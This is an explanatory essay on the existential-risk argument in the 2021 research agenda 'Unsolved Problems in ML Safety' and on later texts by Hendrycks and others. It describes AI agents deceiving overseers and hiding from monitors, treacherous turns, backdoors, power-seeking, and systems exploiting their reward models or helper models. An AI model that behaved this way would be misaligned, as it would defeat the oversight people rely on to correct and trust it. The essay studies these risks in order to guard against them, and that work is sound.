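# The existential-risk case in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021)

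## What the 2021 paper proposed and what it said about catastrophe

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is a research agenda on the safety of machine learning (ML), the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn their behaviour from data. Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt posted it to the preprint server arXiv in September 2021 and last revised it in June 2022. They divided the field's open problems into four areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (reducing hazards inherent in the model) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in the setting where people use the model).

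The agenda also has a place in the debate over existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. A casual reader could miss this, because most of the examples concern things like road signs, share prices and video games, and the paper never describes how an ML system might cause human extinction. Hendrycks later wrote that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the subject. The paper discusses extreme outcomes only in a few scattered paragraphs of the main text and an appendix.

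### The authors and the agenda of 2016

In 2021 Hendrycks was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, where Steinhardt was on the faculty. Carlini worked at Google Brain and was known for breaking other researchers' defences of neural networks. Schulman had co-founded OpenAI. Hendrycks later said that they wrote the paper for the ML research community. For each problem, they gave a motivation and listed projects that ML researchers could start on.

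Schulman and Steinhardt had earlier helped to write a similar agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it (negative side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper even though nobody can check every decision (scalable oversight). It should try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and it should cope with being moved from the office to a factory floor (distributional shift). All five are accidents in the paper's sense, meaning unintended harm that comes from poor design.

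Public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) argued that one could discuss accidents productively without such "extreme scenarios", which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Olah (2016) made the same complaint about earlier work in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog. But Amodei and colleagues did not dismiss long-term risk. They expected practical work on current systems to help against both short-term and long-term risks, and the same expectation appears in the 2021 paper.

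Hendrycks and his co-authors presented their list as a revision made with five years of hindsight. They kept robustness and parts of alignment, and added problems that recent progress had created, such as unplanned abilities that appear in very large models. They also made attackers a central concern. Deliberate attacks come up in all four areas of the 2021 list, whereas the 2016 list covered accidents and treated security and abuse as related topics outside it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contains a similar comparison, in which the later agenda is broader because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

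### Three reasons for starting early

Before turning to the problems, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues that researchers should not wait for more powerful systems to start working on safety. The first reason it gives is that early design choices are hard to change later. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. It also gives the example of the internet, whose designers built an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for that. The second reason is that flaws in a solution can take time to find. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review and stood for about a decade before another mathematician found the flaw.

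The next reason is that older engineering methods do not carry over to ML. A software engineer can read a program, isolate a faulty module and repair it, but a neural network's behaviour depends on learned numerical weights that nobody can read in this way. The network has no clean modules to isolate, and it may develop abilities that no one designed. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" points out that safety methods for electromechanical hardware failed to cover the problems that software introduced, and predicts that software safety methods will likewise fail to cover the problems that ML introduces.

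The last reason is competition, as in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing was trying to keep pace with a competitor, took shortcuts on safety and put pressure on inspectors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Regulation would not necessarily have helped in time, since strict rules usually follow a disaster and can only prevent later ones. The paper does not apply this point to disasters that humanity cannot recover from, where it is a good part of the argument for working on existential risk in advance.

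### Robustness and monitoring

One of the two robustness problems is the long tail of events that are individually rare but so varied that a system in the open world keeps meeting them. Even a stop sign, which seems simple to recognise, can appear printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Rare events can also amplify each other. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and to one another, and shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

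The other problem is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered or built to make a model err. A carefully chosen change to an image can make a neural network confidently wrong, even if a person would hardly notice the change. In practice, the authors are concerned about systems such as malware detectors, where attackers have a strong incentive to find changes that evade detection. Hendrycks (2021), in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a summary for a general ML readership, encouraged researchers to go beyond tiny perturbations and study visible changes and attacks that the defender doesn't know beforehand.

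"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" lists three problems under monitoring. One is anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs or behaviour unlike anything the system was prepared for. Hendrycks illustrated the difficulty with a picture that belonged to none of the categories an image classifier had learned. The classifier assigned it to one of them anyway, with high confidence. A working detector would pass such a case to a human, and could also flag someone using a model maliciously in a new way.

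Under the heading of representative outputs, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls for models whose statements match what they have learned. Part of this is calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a perfectly calibrated model forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Human operators need calibration to know when to overrule a system. The other part is honesty, because a fluent explanation doesn't help an overseer if the model made it up.

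Hidden functionality is the third monitoring problem. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a trigger appears. In Hendrycks's example, a building's face recognition system works properly except that it admits anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. An attacker can plant a backdoor by uploading a few doctored images, sentences or pieces of code to sites such as Flickr or GitHub and waiting for a developer to collect them as training data. Many products derive from one upstream model, so a single compromised model could spread the flaw widely.

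Some hidden functions arise without anyone planting them. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gained the ability to do arithmetic as the company enlarged it, although it had not been trained specifically for that. Users of another model found, after its release, that adding the words "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the pictures. Both abilities are harmless, but "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" concludes that a developer may also release a model without knowing that it has a dangerous one. The paper recommends that large research groups scan their models for capabilities nobody has yet observed.

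### Alignment and systemic safety

Alignment concerns the objectives of ML systems. Developers usually can't measure what people want, so they train on a measurable proxy, such as clicks or an approval rating. Four of the five alignment problems follow fairly directly from this.

*Value learning* is the search for better proxies for things like wellbeing and good judgement, which clicks and watch time leave out or even work against. *Translating values into action* is a separate problem because a system can know what is valuable without acting on it. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" notes that sociopaths have moral awareness too, and adds that a system which breaks its task into smaller goals may end up pursuing those goals at the expense of the original one. *Proxy gaming* means raising the proxy's score without achieving what it stands for. An AI agent in a boat-racing game got a high score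 by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, and never finished the race. In a story about people doing the same, the governor of Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. *Unintended consequences* are bad results that occur without any gaming, as when platforms maximised clicks to approximate enjoyment and many users became addicted.

The remaining problem, *value clarification*, is about the values themselves, which change as people face new ethical questions. The authors want systems that help with the philosophical work, and suggest the philosophy olympiad as a first benchmark. They also concede that the companies that set a powerful system's goals may not be pursuing the public interest, a social problem that technical work does not address.

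Systemic safety means using ML to make the environment around AI systems safer, and the paper gives two examples. ML for cybersecurity would detect intruders and repair insecure code, partly because an attacker who controls the surrounding software can also control the ML system. ML for informed decision making would give leaders forecasts and point out considerations they had overlooked.

Early versions called this area "External Safety" and described it as reducing risks to how people handle ML systems. The authors also changed the description of alignment from "steering ML systems" in 2021 to reducing "inherent model hazards" in the final text. The revision described all four areas in terms of hazards and cited later work, such as a December 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others on training image models. It did not add an explicit discussion of existential risk.

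### The passages on extreme outcomes

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines ML Safety as research meant to help people benefit more from adopting ML, and the definition stresses risks that are rare or lie far in the future. This definition is the first sign that the paper is about more than product reliability. It is broad enough to include existential risk, but a reader who works on self-driving cars would find nothing in it to object to.

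After discussing arithmetic in GPT-3, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" considers abilities that resist detection, including deception. It cites digital organisms in an evolution experiment that evolved to recognise when the researcher was monitoring them and would "play dead" until the monitoring ended, and Volkswagen cars built to evade emissions monitors. It then suggests that an advanced ML agent could become deceptive without any malice if training rewards it for human approval, because deceiving people may be one way to get more approval. An agent that also plans well could be skilled at hiding its deception from monitors. The organisms and the cars show that a test can select for evasion, but extending this to ML agents was a conjecture in 2021, and the paper presents it as one.

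"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives less space to self-preservation and power-seeking. It presents them as examples of instrumental goals, which a system acquires because they help it achieve its other goals. It says in one sentence that such goals sometimes emerge and that researchers could try to detect and mitigate them. It does not go on to discuss how much power a system might gain, or what people could still do once it had gained it.

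"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" discusses global catastrophe most plainly in its section on decision making, which concerns human error. The authors write that nuclear weapons are a dependable technology, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence brought humanity close to catastrophe several times during the Cold War. They expect future crises to be similarly risky as states continue to weaponise ML, and they note that institutions may direct the most powerful future systems.

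### The appendix tables

The appendix has three tables that score the twelve problems. The first adapts a risk framework from the US Department of Defense and has columns for near-term risks to single ML systems, to the organisations that operate them, and to society and its institutions. A fourth column covers future risks, meaning mid- to long-term challenges at all of these levels. The near-term ticks vary a good deal between problems. Adversarial robustness, for instance, has only the one for single systems. All twelve problems have a tick in the future column, so the paper treats them all as relevant to future risks, but the ticks don't show how severe those risks might be.

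The second table matches the problems to five kinds of hazard: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence, long tails, and adversaries and deception. Anomaly detection is the only problem matched to all five.

The third table in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" grades each problem from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. For importance, one dot means that progress on the problem reduces the risks of "catastrophes", two that it directly reduces risks from "potential permanent catastrophes", and three that it directly reduces risks from "more plausible permanent catastrophes".

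| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black swans and tail risks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring | Representative outputs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Hidden model functionality | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value learning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Translating values to action | 2 | 2 | 3 |
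| Alignment | Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value clarification | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Informed decision making | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No problem has the lowest grade for importance, so on the authors' scale every problem on the list bears directly on permanent catastrophes, including the problems that the main text illustrates with stop signs and malware. The five with the highest grade are the three monitoring problems, value learning and proxy gaming. The authors call the table a rough sketch and a snapshot, and they do not argue for the individual grades. They also warn that the grades apply only to the next researcher's effort, because if everyone followed them, the neglected problems would soon be overcrowded.

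### What a reader could infer about existential risk

The appendix suggests that the authors thought some permanent catastrophes plausible enough to rank research by. Together with the main text, it mentions several things that could contribute to one: deceptive agents that plan well, systems that seek power, automated cyberattacks, and leaders who misjudge a crisis. Someone who read only the main text could reasonably take the paper for a broad engineering agenda with a few speculative paragraphs.

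"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not give enough detail to build an account of how humanity would lose its future. It does not define "permanent catastrophe", so it is unclear whether the term means extinction, a lasting loss of human control or something milder. It does not explain why a catastrophe involving proxy gaming is more plausible than one involving a failure of adversarial robustness, even though it says that a learned proxy must withstand the same kind of attack. It also gives no probability or date, and does not indicate whether its four authors held the same view of the danger.

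## How each problem was tied to existential risk

Three later texts give the account of existential risk that the 2021 paper left out. Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, Hendrycks's co-authors on that paper, did not co-write any of them. The first is Hendrycks's commentary in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest for alignment researchers. He discussed most of the paper's problems in a few sentences each, but for proxy gaming he wrote only "Obvious." In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author published *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, an online post with a longer motivation for each problem and a list of criticisms. They did not agree with all the criticisms and answered only a few. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) then restated the case in the terms of safety engineering.

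Hendrycks and Mazeika name eight ways advanced AI might deprive humanity of its future, all of which they call speculative. People might turn AI into a weapon, hand over so many tasks to it that they can no longer govern themselves, or lose the ability to tell what is true because of persuasive AI. A powerful group might use AI to entrench its own values permanently. AI systems might pursue a flawed goal to an extreme, develop abilities or goals that nobody expected, deceive their overseers, or seek power. They write that existential risk from AI is often thought improbable, with some estimates in the single-digit percentages over the next century.

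### The argument from proxies

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" develops the link between adversarial robustness and proxy gaming most fully. A developer trains a neural network, called a reward model, on human judgements to score behaviour as better or worse. This model serves as a proxy for human values, and the developer then trains a second system to get the highest possible score from it.

Every learned network makes mistakes, so the reward model will rate some behaviour highly that people would hate. Training pushes the system trained on its scores towards high scores, even when they come from the reward model's mistakes. People search for adversarial examples in the same way. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to researchers, Hendrycks (2023) described such a system as "functionally adversarial" to its proxy. The system doesn't need hostile intent to behave this way.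 Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the result could be catastrophic if the system also has significant power over human lives.

A proxy that is accurate on average can still lead a system to choose a terrible plan. If the proxy is nearly perfect except for one plan in a million, a terrible one that it scores above all others, its average error is tiny, but a system that can search millions of plans will probably find that one. The goal of adversarial robustness is to keep even the proxy's worst error small. If the proxy's score is always within ε of a plan's true value, for any plan the system could find, then the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best plan, because the proxy can overrate the chosen plan by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε.

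The central step in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is the claim that a network that maximises a learned measure of value has an incentive to find and exploit the measure's errors, which resemble adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended making reward models robust and testing them regularly for loopholes. They did not mention catastrophe in that passage.

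In 2022 Hendrycks and his co-author went further, writing that a fully robust model of human values "should be safe to optimize". This holds only if the model learned the right values. Robustness stops a system from exploiting the model's mistakes about human judgements, but if those judgements were short-sighted, a robust model will reproduce them. Value learning and value clarification would have to address that problem.

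The same argument seems to have changed the ranking of problems. In the 2021 table, adversarial robustness had two dots for importance and proxy gaming had three. In the 2022 post, adversarial robustness has three dots, and proxy gaming is no longer a separate area, on the grounds that it looked like robustness and monitoring problems applied to agents.

One criticism in the post is that most robustness research studies particular small changes to images, whereas a system that games its proxy may produce anything. Methods had also carried over poorly from images to text. Hendrycks and Mazeika studied images because attacks were strongest there, which made them the best place to learn how to defend against a powerful optimiser. They concede that the usual measures of a "small" change may be irrelevant to proxies. They suggest that the underlying method, which trains a network on the worst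 inputs an attacker can find, could still work for proxies given a suitable measure of distance, but they do not propose one.

Another criticism is that robust training made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Most companies did not use it. A more radical criticism is that any two intelligent systems able to reason about each other will collude, so a well-defended proxy might side with the system it is supposed to judge. The post does not reply to this directly, although its authors suggest elsewhere that work on honesty and transparency would make collusion harder.

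### Rare events

An agent can also go wrong without gaming anything, because its situation is new. An image classifier given an unfamiliar picture only mislabels it, but an agent may continue to act skillfully toward the wrong goal. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "competent error" and give the example of a digital assistant that knows how to pay for a flight but picks the wrong destination. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks extended the point to powerful agents, which in an extreme event "could start heavily optimizing the wrong thing".

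The 2022 post has no separate entry for rare events, so it lists no criticisms of their link to existential risk. One objection is that AI companies may solve the problem anyway as they train better models on more data. Writing about robustness in general, Hendrycks and his co-author pointed out that Tesla had collected petabytes of driving data without solving robustness. This evidence about cars in 2022 cannot settle what will happen with more general systems.

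Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Many technologies can reach a point where the remaining risk is acceptable, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risk cannot, because one failure is permanent. If catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate, each additional nine makes them ten times rarer, and civilisation lasts ten times longer on average. At a 1% chance per century the average wait is about 100 centuries, and at 0.1% about 1,000. The constant rate is a strong assumption. If most of the danger falls in a few decades of rapid AI development, an extra nine is still worth having, but the gain in expected lifespan depends on other, later dangers.

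### Anomaly detection and calibration

In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks called anomaly detection indispensable for detecting deceptive AI systems, rogue systems, malicious users, engineered microorganisms and "black balls", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. A detector could alert people and also switch a system to a cautious fallback. To catch pathogens, detectors could continually scan hospitals for unfamiliar organisms.

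One criticism in the post is that detection may come too late: "By the time something is going wrong, we are already dead." Hendrycks and his co-author do not answer it directly, but they write that a successful detector should give substantial advance warning, and that tripwires could catch misaligned systems before they do damage. Whether anyone can build such a detector depends partly on whether dangerous systems show signs of danger while they are still weak. A system that deliberately behaves well until it is strong would show as few signs as possible.

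Another criticism is that a detector does not make the model less dangerous. Hendrycks largely accepted this in 2023. He compared the Titanic's watertight compartments, which were meant to contain a leak, with its lifeboats, which could only limit deaths once the ship was lost. He thought prevention was often more effective but wanted both. Some critics also worry that better detectors would help a totalitarian government watch its population and stay in power. Hendrycks and Mazeika list this among the drawbacks and judge that the benefits outweigh it, but they do not show how they reached that judgment.

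The post argues that even a superintelligence would be unlikely to notice every unprecedented event or new malicious tactic the moment it appeared. This responds to the claim that more intelligent models will easily spot anomalies.

On calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who cannot tell when to trust a model may defer to it too much and "cede too much control". The 2022 texts compare a model's stated confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. If the dials are unreliable, operators learn to ignore them and then miss a real warning. Calibration also matters in models of human values, because a model that is properly uncertain about ethics is less likely to lead a powerful system to pursue a dubious goal to the extreme.

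Critics object that calibration helps only indirectly and that researchers should support work with a direct effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, and that requiring every project to show a direct link to preventing a disaster would exclude safety culture, staffing and inspection, which matter a great deal in other industries. This is a fair point about accidents, but accepting indirect benefits also makes it hard to check how much any one project helps.

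### Honesty, backdoors and the treacherous turn

Honesty research and backdoor detection both address the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers. A model capable of strategic deception could hide such a plan. Hendrycks and his co-author suggest that researchers could counter this by learning to read what a model internally represents as true and comparing it with the model's outputs, or by training models to be honest and then asking them about their plans. Honesty here means asserting what one believes, so an honest model can still be mistaken.

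"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" lists several criticisms of research on model honesty and answers none of them. Researchers had studied lies they had goaded models into telling, and their tools for detecting those lies were fragile. A future model that knows about the tools might evade them. Another criticism is that selecting for models that are both powerful and honest might produce models that tend to gain power without representing that tendency internally. Such a model could answer every question about its intentions honestly and still be dangerous.

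A backdoor resembles a treacherous turn because both stay hidden until a particular condition occurs. Researchers can plant a backdoor and check whether a detector finds it, but they cannot produce a real treacherous turn on demand. Hendrycks treated backdoor detection as a minimum test. He argued that if researchers cannot find what human adversaries have hidden, they have little hope of finding what a very capable AI has hidden. Passing the test would prove much less than failing it, because the AI might hide things in another way.

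This is also the main criticism in the 2022 post. Planted backdoors mostly made a classifier give a wrong label, whereas real deception might involve complex plans and might be represented quite differently in the network. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the problem when assessing Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that searches for a backdoor's trigger. The triggers it recovered did not look like the originals, but researchers could still use them to remove the bad behaviour. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that such work could be irrelevant to existential risk if real hidden behaviour is very different. They claim only "some chance" that it will transfer, based partly on their expectation that deep learning will remain the dominant approach.

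Other critics expect the opposite, that real deception will be easy to find because a model's train of thought will give it away.

### Locked-in values and the pursuit of power

Value clarification addresses the risk that, even if everything else worked, people would build AI systems that reliably pursue the values of their time, and those values would be wrong. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks suggested that an unrecognised moral catastrophe may already be under way, and that humanity would not want to "replicate [it] across the cosmos". AI systems that do good moral philosophy could help people notice such errors before powerful systems make them permanent.

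Some critics reply that moral philosophy makes no progress, or that nobody would trust moral conclusions from a machine. Others would wait for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out its values after surviving the arrival of advanced AI. Hendrycks and his co-author answer that humanity may never get such a period, in which case whatever values exist at the time will spread. Other critics expect more intelligent systems to become good philosophers without special effort. Hendrycks and his co-author doubt this, arguing that highly intelligent people are not especially good at reasoning about vague and abstract questions, though this is weak evidence about machines.

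The 2022 texts also treat power-seeking as a separate research area, because a misaligned agent with enough power could permanently disempower humanity. The proposed research would measure how much power a model has and penalise any beyond what its task requires. Critics doubt that any military would want a weapon that avoids power, or that training can overcome the incentive to seek power, which comes with nearly every goal.

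### Stolen models and decisions in a crisis

Cyberdefence bears on existential risk in three ways. Hackers could take control of a well-aligned system and redirect it. They could steal a dangerous model and copy it, which Hendrycks thought might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. Large automated cyberattacks could also push great powers towards war, and war would encourage them to build AI weapons and other technologies they would otherwise avoid.

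One listed criticism is that it hardly matters who holds an unsafe system, because it will be unsafe in anyone's hands. Another is that funding for cyberdefence could improve attacks. Hendrycks and his co-author had limited the area to clearly defensive tools, such as detectors, and excluded automated penetration testers, which look for ways to break into a system.

Forecasting tools are meant for leaders who must decide quickly and with little information, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Critics say forecasts can give leaders a false sense of security about the rare events that matter most, and a benchmark would need decades of history to test for those. These systemic links have more steps than the argument from proxies, and each step could fail. For forecasting, the forecasts have to be right, leaders have to heed them, and the crisis has to be one that better judgement could defuse. The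 2022 post accordingly gives both problems two dots for importance.

### The risk formula and layers of defence

Hendrycks and Mazeika combine the areas in a formula from risk analysis:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the source of danger, exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using a less toxic chemical, exposure by building its plant far from a town, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. In AI research, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can reduce all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the formula that multiplies these factors "notional", and its multiplication sign only indicates that they interact.

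"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also gives a version of its risk formula that divides by people's ability to cope. If people lose control of a strong AI, that ability may be zero, which makes the risk "limitlessly great". This conveys that extinction allows no recovery, but it can't be used to compare projects, since two infinite risks are the same size.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the four areas of research to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. They want work on all four areas because even a system with well-aligned goals could misjudge an unprecedented event or be hacked.

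Layers of protection can reduce risk substantially, but they don't reduce the part that comes from a failure that defeats them all. In an invented example that takes the formula literally, risk starts at 100 units, and halving the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability cuts it to an eighth, or 12.5 units. But if 10 of the original 100 units come from a single failure that defeats all three improvements, such as a model skilled enough to fool every safeguard, those 10 units remain. The other 90 fall to 11.25, so the total is 21.25. Halving all three factors again lowers the total only to about 11.4, and further halving can't take it below 10.

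Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten independent safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the ten always fail together, the risk stays at 10%, and a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be better. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared. Their analysis was theoretical and excluded monitoring, so it does not test the combination of areas that the 2021 paper recommends, but it does show that the benefit of combining safeguards depends on how independently they fail. Reward models, anomaly detectors and lie detectors may all be neural networks, and if they share a weakness to adversarial inputs, one capable attacker might get through several safeguards.

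Hendrycks called the Swiss cheese model a useful simplification, but a flawed one because it represents an accident as a simple chain of events. He thought competitive pressure between developers would matter more than any of the technical layers.

### Capabilities externalities

Safety research can also make AI more capable in general, a side effect Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. More capable systems may avoid some mistakes, but they can also do more harm, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore wanted research that improves safety more than ordinary AI progress would.

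"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives the example of anomaly detection. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher can report a safety gain simply by training a better classifier. The paper favours methods that improve detection but leave accuracy about the same, and it recommends measuring both and reporting them together.

This test excludes some work that others regard as central to safety. Training a model on people's preferences about summaries or code makes it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration and honesty, and ordinary ML research already pursues accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working directly on calibration and honesty, and on lasting human values rather than preferences about tasks.

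Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer researchers who want to advance capabilities for the sake of safety. Some say they need stronger models to study long-term problems. The two reply that many neglected problems can already be studied, and that the rest of the field will supply stronger models. Others say a well-meaning laboratory should race ahead of less careful ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any laboratory can reliably keep such a lead, and they question whether racing would do more good than putting the same resources into safety.

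*Safetywashing* (2024) tested the measurement problem more broadly by comparing safety benchmarks with general capabilities across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capabilities and training compute, so a company could present ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety. The correlation does not show that safety research speeds up capabilities, which is the more serious concern.

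The preference for few externalities has a drawback. Robust training and limits on power-seeking satisfy the preference easily because they tend to make a system less accurate or less useful, which gives a developer under competitive pressure a reason to leave them out. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge this for both. They hope research will reduce the performance lost to robust training, and for power-seeking they look to a safety culture that takes long-term dangers seriously.

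## How alignment researchers and machine learning researchers responded

Hendrycks also wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that more than a third of the ML research community should work on safety, and that the 2021 agenda was meant to help bring this about. On this view, a project can reduce existential risk indirectly by drawing capable researchers into the field, even if its own results never prevent a catastrophe.

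### Recruiting the machine learning field

Hendrycks thought the open problems needed thousands of researchers. Much of the early work on existential risk from AI had grown up around the effective altruism community, but that community could supply far fewer. He wanted the wider field to take AI safety at least as seriously as engineers take the safety of nuclear power plants. A larger safety community would make safety methods cheaper, so more companies would adopt them. It would also make the many small improvements that a handful of existential-risk specialists could not make alone.

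In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues made a version of this argument that left out existential risk. They wrote that if researchers have solutions ready, regulators can set higher and more specific standards, and companies feel less pressure to cut corners. In the appendix, they outlined a strategy of training staff to build and run advanced systems safely, growing the research community, setting standards such as red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), and forming alliances between universities, industry and government. They ended the appendix by arguing that the field will need a large and capable community whichever problems turn out to matter most.

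Hendrycks expected research devoted only to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, to put off most academics and many researchers in industry, so the paper avoids the term. It also leaves existential risk implicit, hints at it, or uses the phrase "permanent catastrophe" instead. Hendrycks thought researchers who would not act on existing risks would be even harder to persuade about unfamiliar ones.

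Some alignment ideas appear in the paper under other names. Alignment researchers worried about inner optimisation, in which a trained system develops a goal that differs from the one its developers trained it on. Hendrycks and his co-authors introduced this idea through systems theory, with the maxim that "intrasystem goals come first", because they expected this framing to persuade more people. They also drew many examples from text and image models, which most ML researchers studied, and not only from agents in simulated worlds. Hendrycks still thought an existential failure would probably require an agent that could competently make long sequences of decisions.

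He also accused alignment researchers of "textbook territorialism." He asked them to stop sneering at people who worked on problems with near-term uses, such as adversarial attacks, and to welcome strong researchers who did not post on internet forums or belong to effective altruism.

Adversarial robustness shows a difficulty with this strategy of recruiting researchers. The 2021 appendix placed it among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, yet most of that work studied only small changes to inputs. A field can attract many researchers who then work on the version of a problem that is easiest to measure, and recruitment reduces existential risk only if some of them move on to the harder versions.

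### The reception on the Alignment Forum

Hendrycks reported that before publication, well-informed reviewers often gave opposite advice, with some calling certain alignment problems unimportant and others calling the same problems the most critical. The authors responded by including most of these problems.

Steinhardt then cross-posted Hendrycks's summary to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. The summary covered robustness, monitoring and alignment, and left systemic safety to the full paper. It did not mention existential risk, so these readers got the same cautious wording as the general ML audience. The newsletter commentary explained the connection to existential risk, but the paper's lead author wrote it, so it is not evidence that other alignment researchers accepted that connection. Their views are easier to find in debates about particular problems,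 especially robustness.

### Would companies solve robustness anyway?

Andrew Critch raised one objection before "Unsolved Problems" was published. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he scored established research areas by how much he expected them to help. He gave robustness to unfamiliar inputs 1 out of 10, because companies already had strong reasons to build systems that cope with such inputs. He gave preference learning, which resembles value learning in "Unsolved Problems", the same score for the same reason. He also scored how neglected robustness was, at 5 out of 10 in 2015 and 3 in 2020, and expected that score to fall to 1 in 2030.

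Critch gave much higher scores to interpretability and accountability (8 each) and to computational social choice (7), which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. He thought alignment research focused too much on one person and one AI system, when much of the danger would come from interactions among many systems and institutions. He wanted researchers to anticipate what societies would demand of AI and to show that developers could meet those demands.

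The 2021 paper contains a reply, though it does not discuss these scores. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust, but argue that these incentives weaken for events outside past experience, citing a planning guide on strengthening buildings against earthquakes. A carmaker will fix cars that misread ordinary stop signs because the fault loses it customers. An event that has not happened yet loses it nothing, and the company may not survive to pay for the damage if the event is bad enough.

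This reply works only if dangerous failures differ from everyday ones. If the repairs that customers demand also prevent the rare, dangerous failures, Critch's low score is reasonable. Strong incentives can still leave substantial risk. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with Critch that companies had good reasons to work on these problems, but he estimated a 10% chance of an existentially bad alignment failure if nobody made a special effort to prevent one. He disagreed with Critch's ranking mainly because he was more optimistic about governance.

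### Helper models that the main system can exploit

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, took robustness much more seriously in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful "main" system depend on "helper" models, such as reward models, to train it or check it. These plans fail if the main system can exploit its helpers, so the argument from proxies applies to much more than reward models.

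FAR.AI's researchers used their own judgement, not measurements, to rate five approaches on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they can't check alone | Medium | High | High |
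| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplifying an imitator by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as tests and interpretability | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The first two approaches have the highest risk because training directly pushes the main system to raise the helper's score. An imitator only has to match its examples, so it gains little from deception, but its performance stops at roughly human level. Amplification could take it further. The amplified system has a reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, but it knows their weaknesses well, and one bad answer could spread through the rest of its reasoning. An auditing tool gives no training signal, but it can still come under pressure if developers use its results to decide which training runs to continue, or if the main system has long-term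 goals and understands that it is being examined.

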